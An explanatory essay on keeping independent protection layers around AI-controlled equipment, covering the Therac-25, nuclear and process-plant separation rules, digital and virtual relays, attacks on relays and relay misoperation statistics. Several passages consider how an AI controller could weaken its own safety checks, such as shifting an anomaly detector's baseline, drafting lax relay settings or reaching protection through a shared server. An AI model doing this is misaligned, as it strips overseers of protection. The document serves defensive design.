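Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago's radiation therapy centre, wondered whether the Therac-20 had the same problem. His machine had been blowing fuses and tripping breakers since the centre acquired it, sometimes three times a week when a new class of students began using it, and then not for months. Borger found that the students made unusual edits at the console, and that certain sequences of edits blew the fuses. The cause was the same bug as in Tyler, but the Therac-20's independent circuits kept the beam from turning on, so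 it was only a nuisance.

This is good evidence for a separate trip layer, though the two machines differed in other ways. But because the hardware worked so well, nobody learned of the fault for years, and AECL reused Therac-20 routines in the machine without the hardware. Operators at the console must have taken the trips for nuisance trips. Staff at a plant with an AI controller could make the same mistake by resetting the trip each time without checking what the controller had just tried to do.

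AECL's first remedy after Tyler was to have hospitals remove the cap from the "cursor up" key and tape the switch open. This dealt with one bug, but in January 1987 a different one gave a patient in Yakima, Washington, perhaps 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. The program used a variable to record whether it still needed to check the turntable, with zero meaning no. It added one to the variable on each pass through a setup routine, but the variable could only hold numbers up to 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press "set" during one of those passes, while the turntable was still in a position meant only for aligning the patient.

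After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, a consultant to the clinic concluded in September that a device separate from the computer should verify the turntable's position. Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL for one in November, and the clinic's lawyer did the same in January 1986. AECL had instead improved the turntable's position switches and the software that read them, and claimed this had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. Four of the six overdoses came after the consultant's report.

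A position check would probably have stopped the 1987 Yakima overdose, since the turntable was in the wrong place. It might not have saved the patients in Tyler, where the turntable was in the proper position for electrons but the beam was wrong. Catching that fault required measuring the beam itself. An independent device only helps if someone has picked the right thing for it to measure, and that choice gets harder as the controller's tasks get more varied.

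In the 1987 redesign, AECL added a hardware interlock on the turntable and a circuit that stopped the beam after a single pulse above a fixed threshold, whatever the software was doing. That circuit resembles a relay with an instantaneous element, and it could stop overdoses caused by bugs that nobody had found. It still took its readings from the machine's existing detectors, so only its logic was separate. Users also asked for a fixed detector. The hospital in Halifax had already installed one, and Yakima was adding its own.

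The original Therac-25 did badly on the five-part test. Its program positioned the turntable, checked the position, monitored the dose and classified malfunctions by severity. One of its routines let operators change the interlock limits. Leveson and Turner warn against blaming any single cause, and also cite poor follow-up of incident reports and overconfidence in risk figures. Some of that overconfidence came from belief in the machine's protection. An operator testified that her instructors had said it had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible. A real trip layer can also make people overconfident, and it then has to operate more often.

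### Rules that require separation

Nuclear regulators required separate protection long before the Therac-25 accidents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses power reactors under General Design Criteria dating from 1971. Criterion 24, "Separation of Protection and Control Systems", was still listed in CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, last checked for updates in August 2026.

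Criterion 24 allows control and protection systems to share some components. If any single control component fails, or any single shared component fails or is out of service, the remaining protection must still meet every requirement for reliability, redundancy and independence. A reactor could therefore use one pressure sensor for both purposes if it had enough other sensors to trip properly without that one. Plants must also limit the connections between the two systems so that these don't significantly impair safety. NRC's *Criteria for Safety Systems* (1996) explains that the General Design Criteria apply to the power supplies of safety systems as well as to their instruments and controls.

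IEEE 603, an engineering standard that US regulations incorporate, has a clause that covers the 10% in the calculation above. If a single event could make a control system create a dangerous condition and also block the main protection against it, the plant needs another means of protection that the event can't affect. Another clause requires that a protective action, once started, run to completion, and that an operator act deliberately to return the system to normal.

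The NRC has been updating its guidance to match the standard's 2018 edition. The standard requires predictable and repeatable behaviour, which NRC staff interpret in the draft, *Guidance for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* (2025), to mean that a given set of input signals always produces the same output signals. An overcurrent relay meets this requirement easily. Engineers usually run language models with some randomness, so the same input can give different outputs. Turning the randomness off would make the outputs more repeatable, but it wouldn't let anyone define the correct output in advance.

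Under the draft, one approach the staff would accept for controlling access to the safety system is a hardware device that passes data in only one direction. A controller on the receiving side could read the safety system's measurements but would have no electronic path for changing that system's settings. This suits a capable AI controller well, because nobody has to foresee the commands it might try to send. The device does not stop the controller from influencing the safety system through people or through the process itself.

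Process plants follow IEC 61511, which calls the trip layer a *safety instrumented system*. The ordinary control system must be separate and independent enough that it can't compromise the trip functions. The standard also discourages sharing a device, such as a valve, if its failure would both upset the process and disable the trip that should respond. Designers can share such a device only if they analyse the arrangement and show that the overall risk is acceptable. So both industries argue for separation case by case, and a compliant plant may still have shared parts.

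A trip layer that is separate on paper can lose its independence as the technology changes. In *The Therac-25*, written thirty years after the accidents, Leveson observes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

### What regulators advise about AI

Recent documents about AI in nuclear plants aren't binding, but they tend to support the same approach. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) suggest deploying the simplest possible technology alongside AI, so that unknown failures of the AI don't cause harm. They expect the principles of diversity, redundancy and separation to keep applying, so that safety doesn't depend entirely on one layer.

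The regulators also write that nobody has a way to calculate how likely an AI component is to fail once it is part of a larger system. When the controller is an AI model, the "once in ten years" above is therefore a guess, and every figure in the table depends on that guess. The regulators think most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance.

Regulators respond by getting the assurance from the architecture, either limiting what the AI component can do or relying on an independent system whose reliability is known. The other response is to limit how many chances a bad controller gets. Suppose a trip fails 1 time in 100 and, when it works, stays latched until someone has found the cause. A controller that has gone wrong then has about a 1% chance of doing harm before people intervene. If operators reset the trip and let the controller try five times, the chance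 rises to about 5%. The Therac-25 originally allowed up to five one-key restarts. When Canada's regulator told the manufacturer, AECL, in 1985 to remove the option for certain malfunctions, AECL instead cut the number to three.

How often the controller needs the trip layer also matters, even when nothing dangerous happens. The regulators give the example of an AI system that analyses maintenance data for a reactor's turbine and recommends less maintenance. This could lead to more spurious turbine trips, which trip the reactor and put extra demands on safety systems that the AI never touches. In the earlier calculation, a controller that needed the trip once a year instead of once every ten years would lead to harm once in 100 years, even though the trip layer would be just as independent.

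Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy's study for the UK nuclear regulator, describes ways to justify using an AI component. An operator can argue that the plant tolerates any failure of the component, that other parts of the system prevent the harm, or that the AI removes bigger risks than it adds. The first argument works best with physical limits, such as a stop that keeps a valve from opening past a certain flow, or an enclosure around a robot. Engineers then have to show that everything within those limits is safe.

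The second argument depends on monitoring, about which Adelard is fairly sceptical. Monitors that use the model's own measure of confidence are part of the AI component or depend on its outputs, so they share its weaknesses. A monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs has a similar problem, because it has to learn from the training data what counts as familiar. Simple limits on behaviour are easier to trust, but tight limits give up some of the benefit of using AI. Nobody can list all the possible sequences of actions for a fully autonomous system, so Adelard expects monitoring to be reactive, detecting an unsafe state after the system has entered it. A protective relay also works this way, which is acceptable when it can act before the damage is done, as it usually can with an overheating cable.

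The study also considers whether one can show that an AI component is independent of the safety functions. This requires identifying everything the component could do, which Adelard thinks is unlikely to be possible for systems with significant autonomy. Even a component that only keeps logs may affect safety, because operators interpret the logs and act on them. These problems are a serious objection to giving s a precise value. Hardware barriers partly answer the objection because they rule out whole classes of action without anyone having to list them, but the component could still affect safety by influencing what operators do.

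CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises operators of critical infrastructure that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology environments, where computers monitor and control physical equipment. Nine agencies in seven countries, led by the US and Australian ones, issued the guidance jointly. Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and that it can fabricate plausible but false information.

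This advice would let a language model run the tank's heater, with precautions, but not decide when to trip it. The agencies want operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before anyone notices them. They also ask for failsafes that return an AI-run process to conventional automation or manual control, and for thresholds that determine when this happens. Such a handover is gentler than a trip, but it leaves the equipment running. It also needs a working conventional controller or a person who still remembers how to do the job, and the agencies worry that operators will lose that skill.

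The guidance is less strict about learned systems in general. CISA and its partners note that some industrial controllers already run small predictive models for tasks that include maintaining a known safe state. They also expect that software safety thresholds can shift from fixed setpoints to anomaly detection as operators gain experience. Anomaly detection might catch faults that a fixed limit misses. But if the detector learns what is normal from data, a technician can no longer check it against a published curve, and a controller could gradually shift what the detector counts as normal. An operator can add anomaly detection and keep the fixed limit in place.

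## How separate are relays in practice?

An old electromechanical relay comes close to full separation from the control system. It has its own wires from the current transformers, a disk and a spring for logic, and a pickup setting that someone can change only at the relay itself. Most new relays are digital and share much more with the control system. Engineers accepted this for good reasons, including that digital relays cost less and can report their own failures.

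### Inside a microprocessor relay

A microprocessor relay is a small industrial computer. Its input circuits filter the currents and voltages and sample them many times per cycle. Its processor runs *firmware*, the manufacturer's built-in software, which applies the protection rules to the samples. An engineer usually prepares the settings as a file on a PC and loads that file onto the relay through a port. Other ports connect the relay to the substation's network, which it uses to send measurements and fault records and receive commands.

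Most of the software has nothing to do with deciding when to trip. Schweitzer and Whitehead give figures for its growth, from which the last column follows:

| Year | Lines of code | Share for protection | Lines for protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 20,000 | 40% | 8,000 |
| 1996 | 80,000 | 27% | about 22,000 |
| 2005 | 500,000 | 10% | 50,000 |
| 2018 | 600,000 | 7% | 42,000 |

The protection code grew about fivefold over the whole period, while the rest of the code grew from 12,000 lines to 558,000. All the code runs in the same device, so a bug in a networking protocol can take the protection out of service. The extra functions also need settings. One example relay in the paper has 1,200 settings for protection, 5,500 for automation and 1,600 for communications.

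Other functions moved into the relay because it already measured the currents and voltages that operators wanted to see and was wired to the breaker. In 1985 a manufacturer released a device that collected data from several relays and passed it to the SCADA system, so substations needed fewer remote terminal units. Relays later took on more of the automation and communications. Engineers could then read a fault record from the office, and the relay could raise an alarm when its own hardware failed.

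Control commands now often pass through the relay too. *Advancement of Safety Features for Industrial Power System Operations and Control* (Pandya, Pandya et al., 2024) describes a large oil and gas facility where remote commands to open or close high-voltage breakers go through the primary protective relay. The same relay runs *interlocks*, checks that block unsafe operations such as energizing a line still connected to ground. The facility has two relays for tripping, but only the primary one handles commands, because commands are less critical than trips. If that relay is out of service, an operator can still open the breaker from a local panel that doesn't depend on the relays.

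In an arrangement like this, all five parts of the separation are at least partly shared. The control system gets its measurements from the relay's inputs. Protection and control run in one device, on one power supply, and operate the breaker through much of the same wiring. Passwords and access levels determine who can change the settings, so only software separates permission to open a breaker from permission to change a pickup setting.

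A microprocessor relay can detect many of its own failures, so it can be more dependable than an old relay against ordinary failures. It can still be worse protection against a capable AI controller.

### Measurements over a network

The next step was to replace the wires with network messages. IEC 61850 is a family of international standards for communication inside substations. In a digital substation built to these standards, a *merging unit* near the high-voltage equipment converts the currents and voltages to numbers and streams them to the relays over a network called the *process bus*. A relay can also send a trip message over the network to a device that operates the breaker. IEC 61850 allows 3 milliseconds for the most urgent trip messages to arrive, according to the trade site Digital Substation.

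This gives engineers a lot of flexibility. A few fibre-optic cables can replace many copper ones, and a new device can use existing measurements without new wiring.

Relays now depend on shared equipment both to take measurements and to trip breakers. A relay and a controller may get their readings from the same merging unit, so a faulty unit can give both wrong readings. The trip message may cross network switches that carry other traffic. Some protection also needs an accurate external clock, because a differential element must compare currents sampled in two places at the same moment.

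Schweitzer and Whitehead estimated how much these dependencies reduce reliability. They considered differential protection on 100 transmission lines with 10 faults each per year, and ignored backup protection. The scheme would miss 3 to 4 of the 1,000 faults with wired measurements and 23 to 24 with networked measurements.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that human errors in setting up a device rise in proportion to the amount of code in it. Each clock and network switch has 4 million lines of code in the paper's model, so each adds 4,000 millionths of unavailability for human error alone, 40 times the figure for a relay's hardware. With one clock and one switch at each end of the line, this assumption accounts for more than three-quarters of the increase. A switch with 40 times the code probably doesn't have 40 times as many settings that can stop a trip, so the true gap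 may be much smaller. The paper was also written by employees of a company that sells the kind of simple relay it recommends. Whatever the true numbers are, losing both the clock and the switch would affect the protection in the networked scheme but not in the wired one.

### Relays as software on shared servers

Once measurements arrive over a network, a relay no longer has to be a separate box. *Use of Virtual Intelligent Electronic Devices for substation protection and control* (Macdonald, Madrid and Stollfuss, 2026) describes two ways to combine many relays in one computer. *Centralized* protection puts them in a single device whose software is tied to its hardware. *Virtualized* protection runs each relay as a separate program on a general-purpose server, so engineers can update or replace one without changing the others.

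Macdonald and colleagues, writing for CIGRE (an international association of power engineers), point out that many installed relays are near the end of their useful life and take a great deal of engineering, testing and travel to replace. Utilities also have to stock spares for every make and model. With virtual relays, a technician could install any suitable server, and an engineer could update a protection function without visiting the substation.

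Most of the evidence that this works comes from laboratories and a few pilots. Southern California Edison finished a laboratory demonstration in 2025. T&D World reported that Salt River Project, an Arizona utility, had a pilot protecting 24 breakers at a 69-kilovolt substation. In Britain, UK Power Networks has its first site operating in Maidstone and plans five more, according to Digital Substation. In 2026, Siemens announced a product that replaces up to 60 hardware devices with a single server.

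Speed doesn't seem to be the obstacle to using virtual relays. *Towards Large-Scale Deployment of Virtualized Line Differential Protection* (Heap, Sivesind and Nunes, 2026) compared virtual and conventional relays on 5,000 simulated faults at Salt River Project's laboratory. The virtual relay averaged 19.45 milliseconds, with a worst case of 22.09, while the conventional one averaged 20.74, with a worst case of 26.07. Two of the paper's three authors worked on the utility's side, and the third works for ABB, which makes the software. The utility also put virtual differential protection on a real line in March 2025, but as of June 2026 no fault had occurred on the line to test it.

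US rules now allow utilities to run virtual machines on shared hardware, under 11 revised cybersecurity standards for the bulk power grid that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved in March 2026. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) doesn't require utilities to do so, and it keeps an exception for equipment that can't carry out a required security measure. A utility trade group gave protective relays as an example of equipment that will increasingly need the exception. Utilities will no longer need advance approval to use it. This concerned FERC, which ordered the body that writes the standards to set clear criteria, require utilities to report each exception, and give the commission totals every year. CIGRE's guidance on virtual relays is due in early 2028, after many of the first pilots will have been built.

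A virtual relay shares all five parts with other systems. It has no wired inputs, so it gets all its grid measurements over the network. It runs on and draws power from a server that other programs also use. It trips by sending a message, and engineers can replace its whole program remotely.

Much then depends on the *hypervisor*, the software that divides the server into virtual machines and keeps them apart. Virtual relays can be easier to defend than twenty separate boxes, because engineers have only one host to patch and monitor. But an attacker who controls the hypervisor controls every relay on it, which Digital Substation equates with a compromise of the substation. A second server protects against hardware failure, but not against a flaw in software that both servers run. Adam Kampa, an automation engineer at the Californian utility PG&E, told T&D World that the new design is better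 if done correctly, but that doing it badly would lead to "a lot of trouble".

The same server is also an obvious place to run an AI model. Russell Boyer of Dell Technologies, which sells servers, argued at the same event that most substations have no platform modern enough to run one. Red Hat, a software company, advertises a platform that can run both AI models and protection software. This might be a reasonable use of spare capacity if the model only analysed maintenance data. But if the model operated the breakers, it would run on the same machine as the protection software meant to override it, and their separation would depend on the hypervisor.

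### Attacks on protection devices

Attackers have already tried to disable relays. In December 2016, malware known as Crashoverride cut power in Ukraine by manipulating grid control equipment. Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, later re-examined the attack and found that its final phase was a failed attempt to disable protective relays. Joe Slowik, whom SecurityWeek names as the researcher, concluded that the attackers probably wanted to cause the physical damage that relays exist to prevent.

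Attackers in Poland got further on 29 December 2025, when they damaged equipment at 30 or more wind and solar farms and grid operators lost remote control of the sites. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, one of the country's national cybersecurity teams, describes the attack. In two cases, the attackers also disabled protection relays, which shut down and could not restart. According to CERT Polska, the relays would not have been vulnerable to this if their owners had set them up as the manufacturer recommended.

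The farms kept generating throughout, which was good for the grid. But one would also expect this if a relay stopped working and nothing was designed to trip in its place. Equipment that depended on that relay alone would have kept running without protection.

A second Polish case shows how hard it is to know which systems are connected. On the same day, attackers stopped the controllers at a plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people, shutting down its steam turbine. Staff restored the plant quickly and customers didn't lose heat. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the attack to a wind farm, through a private communications network that both sites used. People at the plant had first blamed the shutdown on a mistake by maintenance contractors. CERT Polska now advises operators to trust such networks no more than the internet, unless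 they can check the security themselves.

People carried out these attacks, and nothing in the reports suggests that an AI controller went wrong. But the attackers had to break in, whereas an AI model running a substation would already have legitimate access to its network.

### Learning inside protection

So far the trip rule itself has not been learned from data, however much it shares with other software. Engineers could change that by having a trained model make the trip decision, adjust the thresholds, block another device's trip command, or only raise an alarm.

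An alarm is the easiest to accept, since the fixed rule still works if the alarm is wrong. In Salt River Project's pilot, a virtual relay indicated anomalies before an underground cable failed, and one of the utility's engineers suggested using such signals to find faults early. Blocking a trip is much riskier, because it can leave a real fault connected if the model is wrong.

Saber, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Detecting Cyberattacks on Smart Grid Protective Relays*, tested a cyberattack detector for the differential relays that protect large transformers. In a digital substation, an attacker who can falsify the measurements could make a healthy transformer appear faulty and cause the relay to disconnect it. The detector examines the measurements whenever the relay is about to trip. If it concludes that they are false, the system can block the trip and alert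 an operator.

The researchers simulated a substation with four generators and produced about 50,000 examples of faults and attacks. Each example covered 20 milliseconds, with 32 readings of each of six currents. They wrote the 192 numbers out as text, labelled by phase and by side of the transformer. They used 80% of the examples to fine-tune small language models that could run on a computer in the substation, and tested the models on the rest.

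The best of these, DistilBERT, detected 97.62% of the attacks and mistook no real faults for attacks. It took an average of 5.39 milliseconds on a PC with a consumer graphics card, which is fast enough for this kind of relay. But the language model was hardly better than older methods. A conventional neural network that processed the numbers directly detected 96.98% of the attacks. When false data was combined with a timing attack, the two were practically equal, at 97.20% and 97.24%.

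At the highest noise level tested, the conventional network remained 99.77% accurate, while DistilBERT fell to 89.61%. The published figures imply that attacks made up only about 7% of the test cases, so a model that missed every attack but recognised every fault would have scored about 93%. DistilBERT scored lower, so it must have classified at least 3% of real faults as attacks. If it could block trips, it would have left those faults connected. The noise was heavier than a modern substation should have, and Saber and colleagues recommend high-precision measuring devices, but a trip layer should not depend on low noise.

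The perfect score without noise also warrants some caution. The test contained roughly 9,300 faults, and zero errors in that many is statistically compatible with a true error rate of about 1 in 3,000. The simulated faults also varied less than real ones will, because they all came from one model of a substation, with generation between 350 and 360 megawatts.

Saber and colleagues intend their detector to supplement the relay, and they warn that attackers could target the detector itself with carefully designed inputs. The stronger objection is that the relay is vulnerable because its measurements travel over a shared network, where an attacker can falsify them. A relay with its own wires to the current transformers doesn't have this weakness, so it doesn't need a learned model that can veto its trips.

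### If AI drafts the settings

A fixed relay could also come to depend on AI through its settings file. Language models can already write code and engineering documents. A utility with thousands of relays, each with over a thousand protection settings, would have an obvious reason to let a model draft those settings.

The relay would still be non-learned in one sense, since it would apply a published formula to fixed numbers, but those numbers would come from a model. Suppose a model proposes raising a feeder relay's pickup from 400 to 500 amperes to prevent nuisance trips. An injection test can't show whether 500 is right, because that depends on whether the smallest fault on the feeder draws more than 500 amperes. If the model also supplied the estimate of the smallest fault, checking the new setting against that estimate proves very little.

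The danger is greatest when the model that sets the relay, or a closely related one, also runs the equipment. If the model underestimates how hot a cable gets, it will overload the cable and also set the relay too high to catch the overload. This is a common-cause failure, even if the relay has separate sensors, power and wiring. A model that has learned to avoid interruptions might also set pickups high.

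Engineers can reduce the risk by calculating the limits independently, from network data that the model did not provide, and keeping them fixed until a person approves a change. This is practical for a pickup and a time multiplier because the formulas are short. It is much harder for thousands of automation settings, where interactions between several pieces of logic can make an error difficult to find. If a model could revise the settings every night without approval, the model would be choosing the limits, even though the relay itself is not learned.

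### Restoring the separation

Engineers can recover much of the lost separation, and the first step is to keep the relay wired directly to the breaker. A relay can send all its data over a network and still trip the breaker through a contact, a battery and the breaker's trip coil. If its current transformers are also wired directly to it, a failed network switch, clock or server can't stop it from detecting or clearing a fault.

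The second is to allow changes to settings only on site. At the oil and gas facility that Pandya and colleagues describe, equipment such as disconnect switches has a local/remote switch that blocks commands from the SCADA system when set to local. A similar key switch could block changes to a relay's settings and firmware, as long as it interrupted the electrical path rather than relying on the relay's software to block the changes. Someone would then have to drive to the substation for each update, and virtual relays are meant to remove the need for such trips.

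Operators can still get data from such a relay if the link can physically carry signals only outward. US nuclear regulators have proposed to accept a one-way device of this kind for reactor safety systems. Engineers would keep the measurements, fault records and self-test alarms, which provide most of the benefit of remote diagnosis. They could no longer send remote commands through that relay, so the control system would need another path to the breaker.

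Schweitzer and Whitehead propose a relay that only does protection, with under 100,000 lines of code and about 700 settings instead of 8,300. A separate automation controller would handle the SCADA system and networking, so the relays would keep working if the controller failed or needed an update. Using the same method as before, they estimate that this scheme would miss 1 to 2 faults in 1,000, about half as many as the conventional one.

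Their design addresses complexity and outside attackers, but it doesn't fully protect the relays from the controller itself. Engineers would still reach the relays through the automation controller, so an AI model running there could reach the relay settings too. The relay would also need a one-way link or a key switch.

A utility can get this protection and still keep its complex relays. A virtual relay can handle the fast and selective trips, with a plain overcurrent relay beside it that has its own current transformers, a wired trip and no network connection. The plain relay can have a higher pickup and a longer delay, so that it trips only when the virtual relay has failed to. When a utility moves its protection onto servers, the cheapest plain relay may be one of the old ones it was about to remove, provided that someone keeps testing it.

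## How often do relays trip when they should not, or fail to trip?

A backup relay can also trip when nothing is wrong. Owners of high-voltage equipment in North America have to report false, late and missed trips, so there is a public record of how often each happens.

Regulators summarize the reports as a *misoperation rate*, the number of misoperations divided by the number of times protection systems operated. NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, enforces reliability standards for the grid in the US and much of Canada. According to NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025), there were 1,085 misoperations in 19,370 operations in 2024, a rate of 5.6%, down from 6.4% in 2020.

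The rate varies by region. On the western grid it was 4.55% in 2024, the lowest there in five years, according to the *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025) from WECC, which oversees the grid's reliability. WECC's later quarterly updates gave 4.8% for the second quarter of 2025 and 3.4% for the third. The Midwest Reliability Organization's *2026 Regional Summer Assessment* (2026) gives 6.3% for 2025 in its region, in the middle of the continent. In Texas the rate rose from 4.6% to 6.0%, according to Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026).

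So after a century of practice, something still goes wrong in about one operation in twenty.

### What the misoperation rate leaves out

The 5.6% rate counts both false trips and failures to trip, so it doesn't show what share of faults relays miss. If a utility's relays trip correctly 95 times in a year and falsely 5 times, its rate is 5%, even though they haven't missed any faults. A utility whose relays cleared 95 faults and missed 5 would have about the same rate but a much bigger problem.

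The misoperation rate also depends on the weather. Lightning and falling branches cause faults, most of which relays clear correctly, and each correct trip adds to the denominator. But many misoperations happen without a fault, and MRO finds that their number doesn't follow the number of correct trips. If a region has 20 of these every quarter, they add 2 percentage points to the rate in a stormy quarter with 1,000 operations and 8 points in a calm quarter with 250, even though the relays are equally good in both.

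In the Northeast, the misoperation rate rose from 8.3% in 2023 to 12.3% in 2024, partly because misoperations rose from 145 to 191 and partly because operations fell from 1,752 to 1,559. NERC thinks operations probably fell because of milder conditions, better tree trimming or investment in equipment, all of which are good for the grid. It attributes the extra misoperations partly to flooding, repeated errors on equipment that owners hadn't yet fixed, and one company's new reporting criteria.

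Misoperation counts leave out some errors. NERC's definition of a misoperation covers the *composite* protection system, meaning all the protection for a piece of equipment. If one of two relays has failed and the other clears the fault on time, there is no misoperation to report. WECC therefore advises owners to check both sets of relays after every trip, even a successful one. Errors that happen while a crew is working on site aren't counted. A relay that has failed unnoticed stays out of the statistics until a fault occurs on its circuit.

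Finally, the rate gives every error the same weight. WECC's *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026) reports 53 misoperations in 1,223 operations in the fourth quarter of 2025, a rate of 4.3%, which earned a green rating. But in six of the 53, the protection tripped late or failed to trip during a fault. That is more than usual, and WECC plans to look into it. These errors are worse than needless trips because the fault stays on the grid longer and relays farther away have to clear it.

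Six in 1,223, or about 1 in 200, is a rough estimate from a bad quarter of how often the protection acted late or not at all when a fault occurred. A single relay would do worse, because the figure also reflects the help of any second relay on the same equipment.

NERC introduced an impact score in 2024 to supply the missing weights. It runs from about 0.3 to 1 and depends on the voltage, the type of equipment, the cause and the kind of error. The highest score for 2024 in the Great Lakes and mid-Atlantic region was 0.94, according to ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025). In that case, protection failed to disconnect a generator from the 345-kilovolt grid during a fault because of a mistake workers had left behind.

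Misoperations are also common in larger disturbances. NERC found them in 34 of the 60 transmission events that it analysed for 2024, and in 46 of 70 the year before. These shares are high partly because of what NERC counts as an event. One common type is an outage of three or more pieces of equipment "contrary to design", and needless relay trips are one of the main causes of such outages.

### Needless trips are far more common than missed faults

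In the West, mistakes in settings, logic and design caused 104 misoperations in 2024. WECC breaks them down by what the protection did:

| What happened | Number |
|---|---|
| Needless trip during a fault elsewhere | 70 |
| Needless trip with no fault | 25 |
| Failure to trip during a fault | 4 |
| Late trip during a fault | 4 |
| Late trip with no fault | 1 |

The 70 cases in the first row are mostly coordination failures in a broad sense. A relay tripped in response to a real fault that another relay should have handled.

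All 30 misoperations that WECC attributes to relay failures in 2024 were needless trips, and so were all 16 from communications failures. Including those in the table, 141 of 150 misoperations were needless trips. *NERC MISOPS*, a study of the continental data by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, also found that needless trips were by far the largest category.

This imbalance is partly deliberate. WECC explains that engineers who have to choose generally favour dependability over security against false trips. A needless trip takes a healthy line out of service, often while other lines can carry its load, whereas a missed fault can destroy a transformer that takes a long time to replace.

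But false trips could make up most of the reports even if relays were just as bad at detecting faults as at avoiding false trips. A relay can miss only the few faults that occur each year, while it can trip falsely at any hour.

### People cause as many errors as hardware

Incorrect settings caused 41% of the West's misoperations in 2024, and failed relays caused 14%. WECC attributes 57% of the total to human error, which includes incorrect settings, logic errors, design errors and mistakes that field crews left behind. It attributes another 32% to failed components. The rest had other or unknown causes.

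In ReliabilityFirst's region, human causes accounted for 39% of misoperations from 2020 to 2024, equipment for 44%, and unknown or other causes for 17%. The two regions may differ less than these figures suggest, because some categories mix human and equipment causes. For example, ReliabilityFirst counts trouble with the current and voltage inputs as an equipment problem, but says that people cause some of it.

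The field crews' mistakes are ordinary ones, such as leaving a test switch open, reversing the polarity of a current transformer, or loading one relay's settings into another. WECC finds that wiring errors were the largest group every year from 2020 to 2024.

Effort can reduce human error. Misoperations in ReliabilityFirst's region fell from 277 in 2016 to 133 in 2024, and the organization believes its quarterly peer reviews helped. In those reviews, engineers from member companies go through each other's reports and present instructive cases. Owners also replaced old equipment and updated old designs, so the reviews can't account for the whole decline.

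In the West, by contrast, misoperations from incorrect settings rose from 55 in 2023 to 88 in 2024, even as the overall misoperation rate fell. WECC suggests that this may be because engineers are not used to configuring new microprocessor relays, and because experienced staff have been lost. All 104 errors in the table above involved microprocessor relays. This is weak evidence for the complaint that modern relays have too many settings, because nearly all new installations use microprocessor relays, and setting errors are most likely in new installations.

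Old relays also fail, which matters to anyone planning to keep one as a simple backup. In the West, electromechanical relays account for a steady share of relay failures even though fewer remain in service each year. WECC thinks this could mean they fail more often as they age.

A trip layer for an AI-controlled machine would probably have worse figures than these at first. Its designers would be choosing limits for a new kind of equipment, with no past cases to learn from and perhaps nobody outside the company to review the settings.

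### Voting among relays

False trips are usually more common than missed faults, although the first section's voting example gave both the same rate. Suppose instead that a single relay misses 1% of faults and trips falsely on 2% of harmless disturbances, that the relays' errors are independent, and that the circuit has 10 faults and 100 harmless disturbances a year.

- If either of two relays can trip the breaker, a fault goes uncleared only when both miss it: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. A false trip needs only one mistake: 1 − 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.0396.
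- If both must agree, the two calculations swap. The pair misses a fault with probability 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0199 and trips falsely with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004.
- If any two of three can trip the breaker, the scheme misses a fault when exactly two relays miss it or all three do: 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298. For false trips, the same formula gives 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.001184.

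| Arrangement | Chance of missing a fault | Chance of a false trip | Missed faults per year | False trips per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One relay | 1% | 2% | 0.1 | 2 |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 3.96% | 0.001 | 4 |
| Both of two | 1.99% | 0.04% | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.12% | 0.003 | 0.12 |

Two-of-three voting misses one fault about every 300 years, compared with one every 10 years for a single relay, and trips falsely about once every 8 years instead of twice a year. It needs three relays, three sets of wiring and a voting circuit that can itself fail.

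These results depend heavily on the assumption that the relays miss faults independently. Suppose that a tenth of each relay's misses have a cause that affects all the relays at once. Each relay still misses 1% of faults, but on 0.1% of faults they all miss together. The two-of-three scheme now misses 0.12% of faults, four times as many as before, and the either-of-two scheme misses 0.11%, eleven times as many.

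The misoperation reports suggest that shared causes of failure are common, since one engineer may calculate the settings for all three relays from the same faulty model of the network. Having a second engineer calculate one relay's settings from separate data would help, whereas buying the relays from three manufacturers would leave the same error in all three.

### Two blackouts in which relays tripped together

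Relays can also trip together because the same disturbance reaches all of them. On 14 August 2003, such trips turned a local problem in Ohio into a blackout for about 50 million people in the US and Canada.

According to the final report of the joint US-Canadian task force (2004), three 345-kilovolt lines in northern Ohio sagged into overgrown trees between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m., although none was carrying more than its rated load. Relays correctly tripped all three. The utility, FirstEnergy, didn't realize how weak its grid had become, because its alarm software had failed soon after 2 p.m. The power that the three lines had carried moved to other lines and overloaded them.

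Shortly before 4:06, a backup distance element tripped another 345-kilovolt line, Sammis–Star, although the line had no fault. On an overloaded grid the voltage is low and the current high, so the impedance such an element calculates can fall below its trip threshold.

Take the line from the earlier example of distance protection, which has an apparent impedance of 160 ohms in normal operation, and suppose its backup element trips below 60 ohms. If the current climbs from 500 to 1,200 amperes and the voltage sags from 80,000 to 70,000, the result is 58 ohms, and the element treats the heavy load as a distant fault. (Actual relays also use the phase angle between voltage and current, which normally helps to tell the two apart, but not always enough on a badly stressed grid.)

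The loss of Sammis–Star pushed more load onto the remaining lines. Backup elements on lines across Ohio and Michigan then tripped in the same way. About seven minutes later the cascade was essentially over, and more than 500 generating units had shut down.

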